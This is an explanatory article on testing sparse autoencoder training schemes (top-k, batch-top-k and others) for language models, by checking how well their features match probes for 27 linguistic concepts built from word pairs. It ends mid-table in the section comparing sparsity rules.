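# Evaluating sparse autoencoder training schemes by how well their features match linguistic concepts

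## What a sparse autoencoder is and why known concepts are used to test it

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal numbers of a larger network, usually a language model, to break those numbers into parts, called features, that a person can understand. A typical SAE has tens of thousands of features, and only a few dozen or a few hundred are active on any one word. Researchers use several training schemes (the rules that keep most features inactive). These schemes produce different features, and it is not obvious how to tell which scheme produces better ones. One way is to take properties of language that people can already name, such as verb endings, word opposites or the difference between English and French, locate each one in the language model using pairs of words, and measure whether any single feature tracks it. Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025) compared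 four training schemes this way in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, using Pythia, a family of openly available language models.

### Activations and concept directions

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it represents each token as a list of numbers called an activation. In the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2, this list has 4,096 entries, so an activation is a point in 4,096-dimensional space. Most individual entries are uninterpretable. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) remark in *Toy Models of Superposition* that neurons with one clear meaning seem to be rare in large language models; many respond to several unrelated things.

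The linear representation hypothesis, in its simple form, is that each concept has a direction in activation space, and that moving an activation along that direction changes only that concept. A standard example comes from older models that assigned one vector to each word. In these models, subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "woman" gives nearly the same result as subtracting the vector for "king" from the vector for "queen".

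*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) defines a concept as anything that can vary in isolation, as when a text changes from English to French and keeps its meaning. "Linear" has had at least three senses in this context. It can mean that word pairs which differ only in the concept differ by parallel vectors, that a weighted sum of the activation's entries predicts the concept's value, or that adding a vector to the activation changes the concept in the model's output. Park and colleagues proved that these three senses agree, given a suitable way of measuring angles, but only for the last layer, just before the model picks its next word. Liu and colleagues train their SAEs on that layer, so the restriction affects them little, but the proof doesn't cover the many SAEs that other groups train on middle layers.

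Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis (all concepts are directions) from a weak one (some are). The strong version looks false, because days of the week and months of the year lie on circles in GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B, and the numbers in addition problems lie on a spiral in several models. The weak version is hard to refute but also hard to generalize from, because success with one concept in one model is little evidence about another concept or model. For example, Lee and colleagues note that GloVe, an older set of word vectors, scored 75% on one test of word analogies but under 30% on a larger one, the Big Analogy Test Set, which is the source of most of the word pairs in Liu and colleagues' test. But a test of SAEs only needs the weak version to hold for the particular concepts and model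 being tested, and a researcher can check that directly.

### More concepts than dimensions

A model with 4,096 dimensions could hold only 4,096 concepts if each concept needed a direction perpendicular to all the others. Language seems to require far more. According to the superposition hypothesis, the model represents more concepts than it has dimensions by using directions that overlap slightly.

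Elhage and colleagues showed this in a very small network that had to store five properties of its input in two dimensions. When all five were usually present, the network gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When each property was absent 80% of the time, it stored four of them, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90% it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Storing more properties than dimensions causes interference, because a property that is present makes its neighbours look faintly present too. These faint traces rarely add up if few properties are present at once, so storing the extra properties is worthwhile when they are rare. The number of almost perpendicular directions also grows exponentially with the dimension, so high-dimensional spaces have much more room. Elhage and colleagues say that it is very unclear what carries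 over from such toy networks to real ones.

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, put the bargain into mathematics. Write the activation as a sum over $m$ concepts, each with a strength $c_i$ and a direction $a_i$, and read concept $i$ off with a vector $b_i$:

$$x = \sum_{i=1}^{m} c_i a_i, \qquad \langle b_i, x\rangle = \sum_{j=1}^{m} c_j \langle b_i, a_j\rangle .$$

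The reading should equal $c_i$, and every term with $j \neq i$ is interference. Suppose that at most $k$ concepts are present, each with strength at most 1, and that every overlap between $b_i$ and another concept's direction is smaller than $\varepsilon/k$. Then the total interference stays below $\varepsilon$. Garg and colleagues proved that on the order of $k^2 \log m$ dimensions are enough for this, and that far fewer would not be. So $m$ can be exponential in the number of dimensions if $k$ is small. If the decoder can be nonlinear, about $k\log(m/k)$ dimensions are enough, so an activation can contain a concept that no single weighted sum recovers accurately. For SAEs, the result of Garg and colleagues also implies that the vector $b_i$ that reads a concept need not point in the same direction as the vector $a_i$ that writes it.

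Much of this literature uses "feature" both for a property that the model represents and for a unit that an SAE learns. Whether the two match is in dispute, so it is safer to call the property a "concept" and the unit a "feature".

### The equations

An ordinary autoencoder squeezes its input into a short list of numbers and rebuilds the input from the list. As *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) explains, an SAE does the same rebuilding on a different principle: the list may be longer than the input, but only a few of its entries may differ from zero. An encoder turns the activation $x$ into feature values $z$, and a decoder turns those into a rebuilt activation $\hat{x}$:

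$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{j=1}^{m} z_j d_j .$$

Here $m$ is the number of features, and $\sigma$ is a simple function that switches features off, such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The vector $d_j$, column $j$ of the decoder matrix, is the decoder direction of feature $j$. Each feature adds its decoder direction, scaled by the feature's value, to the rebuilt activation. This sum has the same form as the superposition formula, so if activations are sums of a few directions out of many, an SAE might recover those directions. For example, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on the model Gemma-2-2B with 73,728 features, 32 times the number of entries in the activation, and allowed 80 to 320 of them to be active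 at a time.

In the standard version, training adjusts the matrices and the offsets $b$ to minimize the average over many activations of

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1 .$$

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error. The right-hand term penalizes feature activity by adding up the feature values and multiplying the total by a constant $\lambda$. Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025) warn in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* that without this penalty, an SAE could reproduce its input and disentangle nothing. For example, with two features per entry of the activation, one for positive values and one for negative values, the SAE could copy $x$. A larger $\lambda$ leaves fewer features active and makes the reconstruction worse. Implementations often also fix the length of the decoder directions. Otherwise, training could lower the penalty by shrinking every feature value and lengthening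 every $d_j$ to match, without changing anything else. Some training schemes replace the penalty with a cap on the number of active features.

### Why low reconstruction error is not enough

That objective rewards any small set of directions that adds up to the right vector. Researchers hope these directions will correspond to concepts, but neither term in the objective refers to meaning.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives a simple case where this hope must fail. If two properties always occur together in the training data, no objective based on reconstruction can reliably separate them without further assumptions. Suppose every French passage in the training text were also a legal text. One feature for "French and legal" would reconstruct the activations as well as two separate features would. If the two concept directions are perpendicular and equally strong, the merged feature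 would also have a smaller sparsity penalty, about 1.4 units instead of 2, so the sparsity term would favour merging them. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) lists other known problems, including splitting, where one concept is divided among several narrow features, and absorption, where a narrow feature takes over some of the cases that a general one should cover.

Korznikov and colleagues measured how wide the gap between reconstruction and feature recovery can be. They made artificial activations with 100 entries each, combining about 20 of 3,200 known directions at a time, and trained four kinds of SAE with exactly 3,200 features and a target of 20 active ones. They scored reconstruction by explained variance, which is 0 for an SAE that always guesses the average activation and 1 for a perfect one. When all directions were equally frequent, three of the four kinds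 reached about 0.67, which would normally pass for decent reconstruction. One of these, BatchTopK, matched only 3 of the 3,200 true directions (counting a cosine similarity above 0.8 as a match). The fourth kind, TopK, recovered 99.9% of them. When some directions were common and most were rare, as in real text, all four kinds reached 0.71, but TopK recovered 43% of the true directions and the others 7–9%, nearly all of them the most frequent ones. Comparing these SAEs by reconstruction alone would have missed a roughly fivefold difference in how many true directions they recovered.

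On a real model nobody knows the true directions, so Korznikov and colleagues compared normal SAEs with crippled ones. Some had decoder directions that stayed at their random starting values; in others the directions could move, but only within a cosine similarity of 0.8 of the start. The SAEs with slightly movable directions came close to normal ones, with an explained variance of 0.79 against 0.85 in one comparison. I would not read too much into that particular figure, one might say, given how loose the limit is:

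 a direction at the limit can still have a cosine similarity of 0.6 with any vector perpendicular to its starting point, and in a space of thousands of dimensions almost every vector is nearly perpendicular to it. Those SAEs had room to learn a good deal. With fully frozen decoder directions the explained variance fell to 0.58, so reconstruction does register the difference between learned and random directions.

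Other common measures showed less difference between normal SAEs and those with restricted directions. One popular method has a language model describe a feature from the texts that activate it most, then checks how well the description predicts which other texts activate it. Normal BatchTopK SAEs scored 0.90 on this, and those whose directions could move only slightly scored 0.88. In another test, which predicts a concept such as sentiment from the single most relevant feature, a BatchTopK SAE with fully frozen directions equalled the normal one at 0.70. Korznikov and colleagues suspect this is because, among tens of thousands of features, some will line up with a concept by chance. They explicitly present these results as a criticism of the measures, not a verdict on SAEs.

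### Known concepts as an answer key

These difficulties arise because no correct labels exist for the full set of concepts inside a language model. In most of machine learning, researchers can compare a system's output with such labels. Artificial data comes with correct labels but is less realistic. For image models, *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) instead compares features with concepts that people have marked in the data.

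Liu and colleagues take a similar approach for language models. Listing every concept is impossible, so they pick a few that are beyond dispute and use labels to train a probe for each one. A probe is a linear classifier that separates the activations on the two sides of the concept. If it succeeds, the activations contain the information in a form that a linear method can extract. The SAE is trained without labels, so the probe's performance serves as an upper bound on what one could expect of it, and the SAE is judged by how close its best feature comes. This tests when a feature is active. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) argues that the usual practice of comparing decoder directions with target directions does not settle this on its own, because whether a feature activates for a given input depends on the encoder.

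The probe is an imperfect reference. Park and colleagues note that if French text were disproportionately about men, a probe for French would also pick up some maleness. Counterfactual pairs, two words meant to differ in only one concept, limit this problem because the probe cannot use what the words share to tell them apart. Chance matches, which worried Korznikov and colleagues, are also a risk here because the test picks the best of many features. Running an SAE with random directions through the same test would measure this risk.

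A more basic objection is that verb endings can be found without an SAE. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* argues that SAEs should be used to find concepts that no one thought to look for, and a test on known concepts cannot directly measure how well they do this. A bad result on such a test is probably more informative than a good one. Verb endings are very common in English text, and SAEs recovered common directions best in the artificial data. There is therefore little reason to trust an SAE on rarer concepts if it misses verb endings, but it may find verb endings and still miss most other concepts.

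Liu and colleagues test SAEs on 27 concepts, such as the change from a verb's plain form to its third-person singular ("accept" to "accepts"). For this concept, they start with 50 word pairs, run the words through a Pythia model, and record the activation at its last hidden layer for each word. Subtracting the activation for "accept" from the activation for "accepts" gives an estimate of the concept direction. If the linear representation hypothesis holds for this concept, the other 49 pairs give roughly the same vector. They label the plain forms 0 and the "-s" forms 1, and fit a probe whose output is a graded estimate of how clearly an activation belongs to the "-s" side. Separately, they train an SAE to reconstruct activations from ordinary text, without labels. Its encoder converts each test word's activation into 32,768 feature values, and they look for the feature whose values best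 match the probe's output across the words. The correlation between the two is the match score. If the SAE has a feature for this concept alone, that feature is low on the plain forms and high on the "-s" forms, and the score is close to 1. If the concept is spread across several features, or shares one with something else that varies from verb to verb, no single feature correlates strongly with the probe's output, however well the SAE reconstructs the activations.

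## The 27 test concepts and their directions

Liu and colleagues took 27 lists of word pairs from Park and colleagues, one of which starts with "accept" and "accepts". Each list represents one concept with two values. The order within a pair matters because reversing it would reverse the direction, so "male to female" always goes from words like "actor" to words like "actress".

### Where the word pairs come from

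Most of the lists come from the Big Analogy Test Set (BATS), which Gladkova, Drozd and Matsuoka published in 2016, but the exact number is unclear. In their main text, Park and colleagues count 22 concepts from BATS, four translation concepts, and one that contrasts common words with rarer synonyms. In their appendix, they attribute eight lists to ChatGPT-4 and one, the countries and capitals, to a file from another project, which leaves 18 for BATS. The appendix goes through the lists by number, so it is probably more reliable, and the sources below follow it.

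| Group | Concept | Example | Pairs in Liu and colleagues | Pairs in Park and colleagues | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection | verb to third person singular | accept, accepts | 50 | 32 | BATS |
| | verb to "-ing" form | add, adding | 50 | 31 | BATS |
| | verb to "-ed" form | accept, accepted | 50 | 47 | BATS |
| | "-ing" form to third person singular | adding, adds | 50 | 27 | BATS |
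| | "-ing" form to "-ed" form | adding, added | 50 | 34 | BATS |
| | third person singular to "-ed" form | adds, added | 50 | 29 | BATS |
| | noun to plural | album, albums | 100 | 63 | BATS |
| | adjective to comparative | bad, worse | 87 | 19 | BATS |
| | adjective to superlative | bad, worst | 87 | 9 | BATS |
| | pronoun to possessive | he, his | 4 | 4 | ChatGPT-4 |
| Derivation | verb to "-able" | accept, acceptable | 50 | 6 | BATS |
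| | verb to "-er" | begin, beginner | 50 | 14 | BATS |
| | verb to "-tion" | compile, compilation | 50 | 8 | BATS |
| | verb to "-ment" | agree, agreement | 50 | 11 | BATS |
| | adjective to "un-" | able, unable | 50 | 5 | BATS |
| | adjective to "-ly" | according, accordingly | 50 | 18 | BATS |
| Lexical, factual or spelling | small to big | brief, long | 25 | 20 | ChatGPT-4 |
| | thing to colour | ant, black | 50 | 21 | BATS |
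| | thing to part | bus, seats | 50 | 13 | BATS |
| | country to capital | Austria, Vienna | 158 | 15 | other file |
| | male to female | actor, actress | 52 | 11 | BATS |
| | lower to upper case | always, Always | 73 | 34 | ChatGPT-4 |
| | frequent to infrequent | bad, terrible | 86 | 32 | ChatGPT-4 |
| Translation | English to French | April, avril | 116 | 46 | ChatGPT-4 |
| | French to German | ami, Freund | 128 | 35 | ChatGPT-4 |
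| | French to Spanish | année, año | 180 | 35 | ChatGPT-4 |
| | German to Spanish | Arbeit, trabajo | 228 | 22 | ChatGPT-4 |

The counts differ because Park and colleagues could only use words that are a single token in LLaMA-2. They worked with the vectors the model stores for its output vocabulary, one per token. LLaMA-2 splits "princess" into "prin" and "cess", so it has no vector for "princess". This left them with 641 pairs. Liu and colleagues instead feed the words into a model. They list 2,024 pairs, nearly a third of which are translations. These are presumably the same lists before the single-token restriction.

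Words that are single tokens can also cause problems. The French words "bas" and "est" are tokens in English words such as "basalt" and "estuary", so several words share each vector. Park and colleagues say they could not correct for this and that it adds a lot of noise.

The 27 concepts are also not all independent. Six of them are contrasts among four forms of a verb, and the directions from the plain form to the other three forms can be subtracted from one another to get the remaining three directions. Likewise, adding the French-to-German and German-to-Spanish directions should give the French-to-Spanish direction. If the concept directions were perfectly consistent from word to word, at most 23 of the 27 would be independent.

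### Two ways to get a direction

The simplest way to find a concept direction is to average the differences over all $n$ pairs:

$$\bar{d} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(x_i^{(1)} - x_i^{(0)}\right),$$

where $x_i^{(0)}$ and $x_i^{(1)}$ are the vectors for the two words of pair $i$. The other way is to fit a logistic probe, which converts a weighted sum $w^\top x + c$ into a probability between 0 and 1, and to take its weights $w$ as the direction. They need not point the same way as $\bar{d}$. Take three verbs in an imaginary model whose activations have only two entries:

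| Verb | Plain form | "-s" form | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| accept | (0, 0) | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |
| add | (2, 2) | (3, 1) | (1, −1) |
| agree | (4, 4) | (7, 5) | (3, 1) |

The mean difference is (2, 0), so it points along the first axis. For each verb, the first entry rises when the "-s" is added, from 0 to 2, from 2 to 3 and from 4 to 7. But the first entry alone is a poor detector, because "agree" (4) is higher than "accepts" (2), and no threshold classifies more than four of the six words correctly. A probe can do better by using the second entry to cancel out the variation between verbs. With weights (1, −1) and an offset $c$ of −1, it gives −1 for every plain form and +1 for every "-s" form. The cosine similarity between (2, 0) and (1, −1) is only 0.71, an angle of 45 degrees.

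In terms of the superposition formula, the mean difference estimates the vector that writes a concept, and the probe estimates one that reads it. How much they differ depends partly on how heavily the probe's training penalizes large weights, which most implementations do to some degree. When both sides have equally many words, a very heavy penalty makes the probe point in almost the same direction as the mean difference. The scikit-learn implementation that Liu and colleagues use has a moderate penalty by default, so in the example it would give a direction between the mean difference and an unpenalized probe.

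Perfect accuracy on a probe's own training words is very weak evidence that its direction is real. Even the smallest model in the SAE comparison, Pythia-70m, has activations with 512 entries, and the longest list has only 456 words. With so few points in so many dimensions, a linear classifier can nearly always separate them, even if the labels are random. The evidence has to come from words that weren't used to find the direction.

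Park and colleagues tested whether each concept has a linear direction. For each word pair, they averaged the differences between the words in the concept's other pairs and measured how far the left-out pair's difference extends in that direction. They compared this with 100,000 random word pairs. The left-out pairs aligned clearly better than random ones for every concept except "thing to part", which seems to have no linear direction in LLaMA-2's output vectors. Because that direction may not exist, we shouldn't expect a single SAE feature to track it.

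They also checked whether directions computed from isolated words carry over to running text. The French to Spanish direction, computed from word pairs, separated French from Spanish Wikipedia passages, while the male to female direction did not.

### Why cosine similarity depends on the coordinates

Comparing two directions by the angle between them seems natural, but in a language model the angle is partly arbitrary. Write $x(t)$ for the last-layer activation after the model has read a text $t$, and $u_y$ for the output vector of token $y$. The model predicts the next token with

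$$P(y \mid t) \propto \exp\left(x(t)^\top u_y\right).$$

The predictions in this formula depend only on the inner products between activations and output vectors. Multiplying every output vector by any invertible matrix $M$ and every activation by the inverse transpose of $M$ therefore leaves all predictions unchanged. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) starts from the same fact. The training objective depends on the vectors only through the predictions, so it has the same value for every choice of $M$.

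For example, suppose two concepts have the output directions (1, 0) and (1, 1), with a cosine similarity of 0.71. The matrix that sends $(p, q)$ to $(p - q,\ q)$ turns them into (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are perpendicular. If we also change each activation $(a, b)$ to $(a,\ a+b)$, its inner products with the two directions are still $a$ and $a+b$. The model therefore behaves identically, even though the concepts looked related before the change and now look unrelated.

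*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that the linear representation hypothesis is a family of hypotheses, which differ in the representations they treat as the same. If all "male to female" differences are parallel, they remain parallel under any change of coordinates, but their direction may not stay perpendicular to "English to French".

Park and colleagues propose to settle the matter by choosing an inner product that fits the meanings. They call two concepts causally separable if each can change freely while the other stays fixed, as sex and language can in "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine". English to French and English to Russian are not separable, because a word can't go both ways at once. A causal inner product is one in which all separable concepts are perpendicular. Checking this for thousands of concepts would be hopeless, so they add an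 assumption: if one draws a word at random from the vocabulary, knowing its value on one concept reveals almost nothing about its value on a separable one. This leads to the formula

$$\langle u, v\rangle_C = u^\top \Sigma^{-1} v,$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the output vectors over the vocabulary. It is equivalent to stretching and squeezing the space until the vocabulary is spread equally in all directions, and then measuring ordinary angles. In the stretched space, the direction that measures a concept and the direction that changes it coincide. The formula isn't the only one that fits the assumption, which leaves one free scale factor per dimension. Park and colleagues set all of these to 1 and say that they have no principle for doing so.

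The formula works reasonably well in practice. Multiplying the male to female direction by $\Sigma^{-1}$ gives a vector that can be added to an activation. Adding enough of it after "Long live the" made "queen" the most likely next word instead of "king". In a set of similar contexts, it raised the probability of "queen" relative to "king" without changing that of "King" relative to "king". Ordinary cosine similarity worked better for LLaMA-2 than the theory suggests, since most separable concepts were already close to perpendicular, but it made frequent to infrequent look related to many concepts that it should be unrelated to. In Gemma-2B, only the causal version reflected meaning.

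*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* disputes how much the perpendicular directions prove, arguing that the orthogonality in this work occurs practically everywhere, even where it should not. This is a fair worry, since random directions in such a large space are almost perpendicular anyway. Park and colleagues also found that related concepts, such as the verb forms, are not perpendicular to each other, which looks like better evidence, but some of this could come from shared words. If two lists both start from "accept", both differences subtract the vector for "accept", so their cosine similarity would be about 0.5 even if the word vectors were random and of equal length. The test with left-out pairs avoids both problems, so it is more convincing than the angles.

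*FishBack* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) provides separate evidence that the choice of geometry has practical consequences for verb forms. They changed the activations of three models at earlier layers to make the third person singular, the "-ing" form or the past tense more likely, and measured how much unrelated predictions shifted. They measured distance by the effect of a change on the model's output, which is a different solution from Park's. When they used ordinary Euclidean distance instead, the unwanted shift was typically 1.3 times as large in GPT-2 Small, 1.8 times in Llama-3-8B and almost 2.5 times in Qwen3-8B.

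This problem only partly affects the SAE test. A probe's output is the inner product of its weights and an activation, and it stays the same if the weights change along with the coordinates. Comparing SAE features with that output therefore avoids the arbitrary choice of coordinates that affects a comparison of angles. The SAE itself still depends on that choice, because its training minimizes ordinary squared distance.

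### The theorem behind the test

Liu and colleagues offer a theoretical reason why concepts should be linear at the last layer. They assume that hidden concepts with discrete values generate both the text so far and the next token. The theorem says that a model which has learned to predict the next token well will have last-layer activations of the form

$$x(t) \approx A\,\bigl[\log p(c_i \mid t)\bigr]_i + b .$$

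Here $c_i$ runs over all combinations of concept values, $p(c_i \mid t)$ is the probability of a combination given the text so far, and the matrix $A$ and the vector $b$ are the same for every text. The activation is approximately a linear function of the log-probabilities of these combinations. 27 two-valued concepts would have over 134 million combinations. *Concept Component Analysis* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) restates the result with a separate log-probability for each value of each concept, which would need only 54 entries.

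In this second form, a concept direction is the difference between two columns of $A$. Suppose a change in the text raises the probability of past tense from 0.01 to 0.99 and changes nothing else. The log-probability of "past" rises by about 4.6 and that of "not past" falls by the same amount, so the activation moves by about 4.6 times the difference between their two columns. This difference is the same for every text.

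The proof equates two expressions for the difference in log-probability between two possible next tokens. The first, from the model's prediction formula, is a linear function of the activation. The second, from Bayes' rule, is a weighted sum of the log-probabilities of the concepts, plus a constant and a remainder. Using one more token than the number of entries in the activation gives enough equations to solve for the activation. If the remainder is negligible, the solution is the formula above.

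The theorem needs several conditions, and they differ a lot in how easy they are to check.

- The model must predict the next token as well as possible. No real model does, though larger ones come closer.
- The output vectors must be diverse enough for the equations to have a unique solution. This is easy to check on any open model, and randomly initialized training almost guarantees it.
- The text must nearly determine the values of all the concepts. This is plausible for a long passage. It is much less plausible for a single word, which is what the test uses: "accepts" reveals its grammatical form but hardly anything about the topic, the tone or the speaker's intention.
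- The probabilities of the concepts given one token must differ little from those given another. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this is hard to verify in practice.
- A further condition, which they call coverage, limits how much the choice of next token can change the log-probability of a concept combination once the text is known.

The coverage condition looks much stronger than its description as mild. Take two tokens $y$ and $y'$ from the proof. By Bayes' rule,

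$$\log\frac{p(c \mid t, y)}{p(c \mid t, y')} = \log\frac{p(y \mid c)}{p(y' \mid c)} - \log\frac{p(y \mid t)}{p(y' \mid t)} .$$

The condition bounds the left side by some $\delta$, and the theorem requires $\delta$ to approach zero. The last term doesn't depend on $c$, so if the condition holds for every combination $c$, the concepts can have almost no influence on whether $y$ or $y'$ comes next. But whether "accept" or "accepts" comes next obviously depends on grammatical concepts. Liu and colleagues restrict the condition to combinations relevant to the tokens in question, which helps, but then the result depends on which combinations count as relevant. The 2026 version lists no coverage condition and still requires the text to determine the concepts almost completely.

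Liu and colleagues trained small networks to fill in missing values in simulated data, where the hidden concepts are known. As the theorem predicts, linear classifiers recovered the concepts more accurately when more variables were visible and the data therefore determined the concepts more fully. This also held for different patterns of dependence among four to eight concepts.

*Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory about language models, describes a related theorem that doesn't depend on how concepts generate text. According to the theorem, under certain conditions, if one model has a linear property of this kind, every model that makes the same predictions has it too. If that is right, linear concept directions result from what a model predicts, not from accidents in its training.

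### The identity-matrix test

To check the theorem on real models, Liu and colleagues test one of its consequences, that the probe for a concept should respond to changes in that concept but not to changes in others. For each of the 27 concepts, they compute a difference vector and the weights of a probe, and scale both to length 1. They then take the inner product of every difference vector with every probe, giving a 27-by-27 table of cosine similarities. Ideally, this table would be the identity matrix, with 1 on the diagonal, where each difference vector is paired with its own probe, and 0 elsewhere.

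They report that the product approximates the identity for Pythia and Llama-2, and for the more recent Llama-3 and DeepSeek-R1. The results appear as heatmaps with a visible diagonal, but they set no threshold for how close to the identity the product must be. The theory doesn't require a diagonal of exactly 1. In the two-dimensional example, the entry would be 0.71 even though the probe is perfect. The evidence is mainly in the diagonal, since random directions would also give values near 0 elsewhere.

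The original test computed the difference vectors and the probes from the same word pairs. Both would pick up the same accidental properties of those words, which would make them more similar on the diagonal. Liu and colleagues therefore repeated the test using half of the pairs for the difference vectors and the other half for the probes. For pronoun to possessive, this leaves two pairs in each half. They used several random splits on five Pythia models, from 1 to 12 billion parameters, and three Llama-2 models, from 7 to 70 billion. As a baseline, they trained probes on randomly permuted labels. Such probes can still fit their training words but would not be expected to align with the concept. The diagonal remained after the split and clearly exceeded the baseline. The tests on Llama-3 and DeepSeek-R1 did not use the split, so they are weaker evidence.

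Liu and colleagues also report the table's overall distance from the identity matrix, measured by the Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of all squared deviations). An all-zero table would have a distance of about 5.2. Because the 27 concepts contain at most 23 independent directions, even a model with perfectly consistent concepts would have a distance of at least 2. Some of the distance therefore comes from the choice of concepts and isn't a failure of the model.

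The split test is good evidence that most of these concepts shift activations in a consistent direction, which the SAE comparison requires. It is weaker evidence for the theorem, because any representation in which a concept produces roughly the same shift for every word would give a similar diagonal, whether or not the activation is a linear function of log-probabilities. The SAE comparison does not depend on the theorem, since a probe that works on new words is a reasonable reference regardless of why the direction exists.

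### What the 27 concepts leave out

None of the 27 concepts is about sentence structure. A model also has to represent which noun is the subject of a verb, or whether a word is inside a relative clause, and isolated words can't show this. Meaning in context is missing for the same reason. "Accepted" can be a past tense, as in "she accepted", or a participle, as in "it was accepted", and the word alone doesn't show which. Liu and colleagues say that pairs of whole sentences that differ in only one concept are very hard to construct, even for human annotators, which is probably why the field still relies on word lists.

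The two-value format is a more basic restriction. The concept of language has many values, and the set can cover four of them only through separate contrasts such as French to German. Other concepts have no natural opposite. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of whether a word is about an animal. It represents such a concept by its own vector, and a concept with several values by a polytope, a shape with corners such as a triangle. Park and colleagues tested this in Gemma and LLaMA-3 on more than 900 concepts from WordNet, a database that arranges words from general to specific. Their format may suit SAEs better, because an SAE feature is usually either off or on to some degree, which is more like "is about an animal" than a scale from male to female.

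Many pairs also differ in more than the concept they are meant to isolate. "Terrible" is rarer than "bad", but it is also stronger. Going from "begin" to "beginner" turns a verb into a noun for a person. German capitalizes all nouns, so "ami" to "Freund" changes the capitalization as well as the language. The effect appears in LLaMA-2, where Park and colleagues found that the direction for lower to upper case overlaps with every translation direction except French to Spanish, the one pair of languages with similar capitalization rules. An SAE feature that only detects capital letters could therefore get some credit for matching French to German.

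The thing-to-colour concept is the extreme case. "Ant" and "black" have almost nothing in common except that ants are often black, so they aren't counterfactual versions of each other in any ordinary sense. One side of the list contains various things and the other contains colour words, so a probe can tell the sides apart by detecting colour words, without any information about what colour an ant is.

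## How each training scheme enforces sparsity

All the SAEs that Liu and colleagues compared on the 27 concepts have 32,768 features. They were all trained on the first 200 million tokens of the Pile, a large public collection of mostly English text, in 20,000 steps of 10,000 activations. They differ in the rule that keeps most features inactive. The 2025 paper compares top-k, batch-top-k, p-annealing and a new rule, the structured SAE. The 2026 paper compares the three older rules with Concept Component Analysis (ConCA), which omits some of the usual parts of an SAE. Neither paper tests the older L1 penalty, although most of these rules began as attempts to fix its problems.

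### The L1 penalty and shrinkage

The L1 penalty is the term $\lambda\|z\|_1$ in the standard objective. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright et al., 2024) describes it as a substitute for the quantity researchers want to limit, the number of active features (the L0 norm). The L0 norm provides no useful gradient, because it doesn't change when an active feature's value changes slightly, and it jumps by 1 when a feature switches on. Minimizing it exactly is also NP-hard, which makes it infeasible with thousands of features. The L1 norm, the sum of the feature values, is the closest convex substitute, and gradient-based training can minimize it.

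The substitution has a side effect, shrinkage. Suppose an activation is $a$ times the decoder direction of a single feature, and this direction has length 1. The best reconstruction has $z = a$, but training minimizes

$$(a - z)^2 + \lambda z ,$$

which is smallest at $z = a - \lambda/2$, or at zero if $a$ is below $\lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 1$, a feature that should have the value 5 ends up at 4.5, one that should have 0.6 ends up at 0.1, and one that should have 0.4 disappears. The penalty therefore distorts features that clearly belong in the reconstruction, and a larger $\lambda$, which leaves fewer features active, distorts the remaining ones more.

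Some of this distortion would not affect the concept test, since a correlation stays the same when every value drops by the same amount. Weak values that fall to zero would still affect it. The L1 penalty also doesn't directly control the number of active features, so researchers have to choose a $\lambda$, train an SAE, count its active features, and try again if there are too many or too few.

### Top-k

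Top-k SAEs replace the penalty with a fixed count:

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}).$$

The encoder first computes a number, called the pre-activation, for each feature. TopK keeps the $k$ largest of these for each token and sets the rest to zero. Makhzani and Frey proposed this for autoencoders in 2014, and Gao and colleagues applied it to language models in 2024. The objective no longer rewards small values, so the active features don't shrink, and the number of active features needs no tuning. Liu and colleagues set $k$ to 32, which leaves about one feature in a thousand active on each token.

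The hard cut-off creates a different problem, because it can leave features permanently inactive. A feature that is never among the $k$ largest contributes nothing to any reconstruction, so it receives no gradient that could improve it. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) describes the usual remedy, an additional loss for these dead features. This loss trains the dead features with the largest pre-activations, usually 512 of them, to reconstruct the part of the activation that the SAE missed. Its weight is small, usually 1/32.

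Top-k also applies the same $k$ to every token. The first token of a text gives the model very little information, while a word in the middle of a technical argument may involve many concepts. With $k = 32$, an SAE keeps up to 32 features on the first token whether or not they are relevant, and may drop relevant ones on the later word. Dropping relevant features can affect the concept test. Suppose a feature for the verb ending "-s" has the same pre-activation for "accepts" and "adds". It can still be active on "accepts" but inactive on "adds" if 32 other features have larger pre-activations on "adds". The feature's correlation with the probe would then drop, even though the encoder had found the concept.

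### Batch-top-k

Bussmann and colleagues apply the limit to a whole batch of tokens. For a batch of $n$ tokens, their rule keeps the $n \times k$ largest values, wherever they occur. Some tokens then have more than $k$ active features and others have fewer, and the average is still $k$. Here is a small example with two tokens, three features and $k = 1$:

| Token | Pre-activations | Top-k keeps | Batch-top-k keeps |
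|---|---|---|---|
| First | (5, 4, 3) | 5 | 5 and 4 |
| Second | (2, 1, 0.5) | 2 | nothing |

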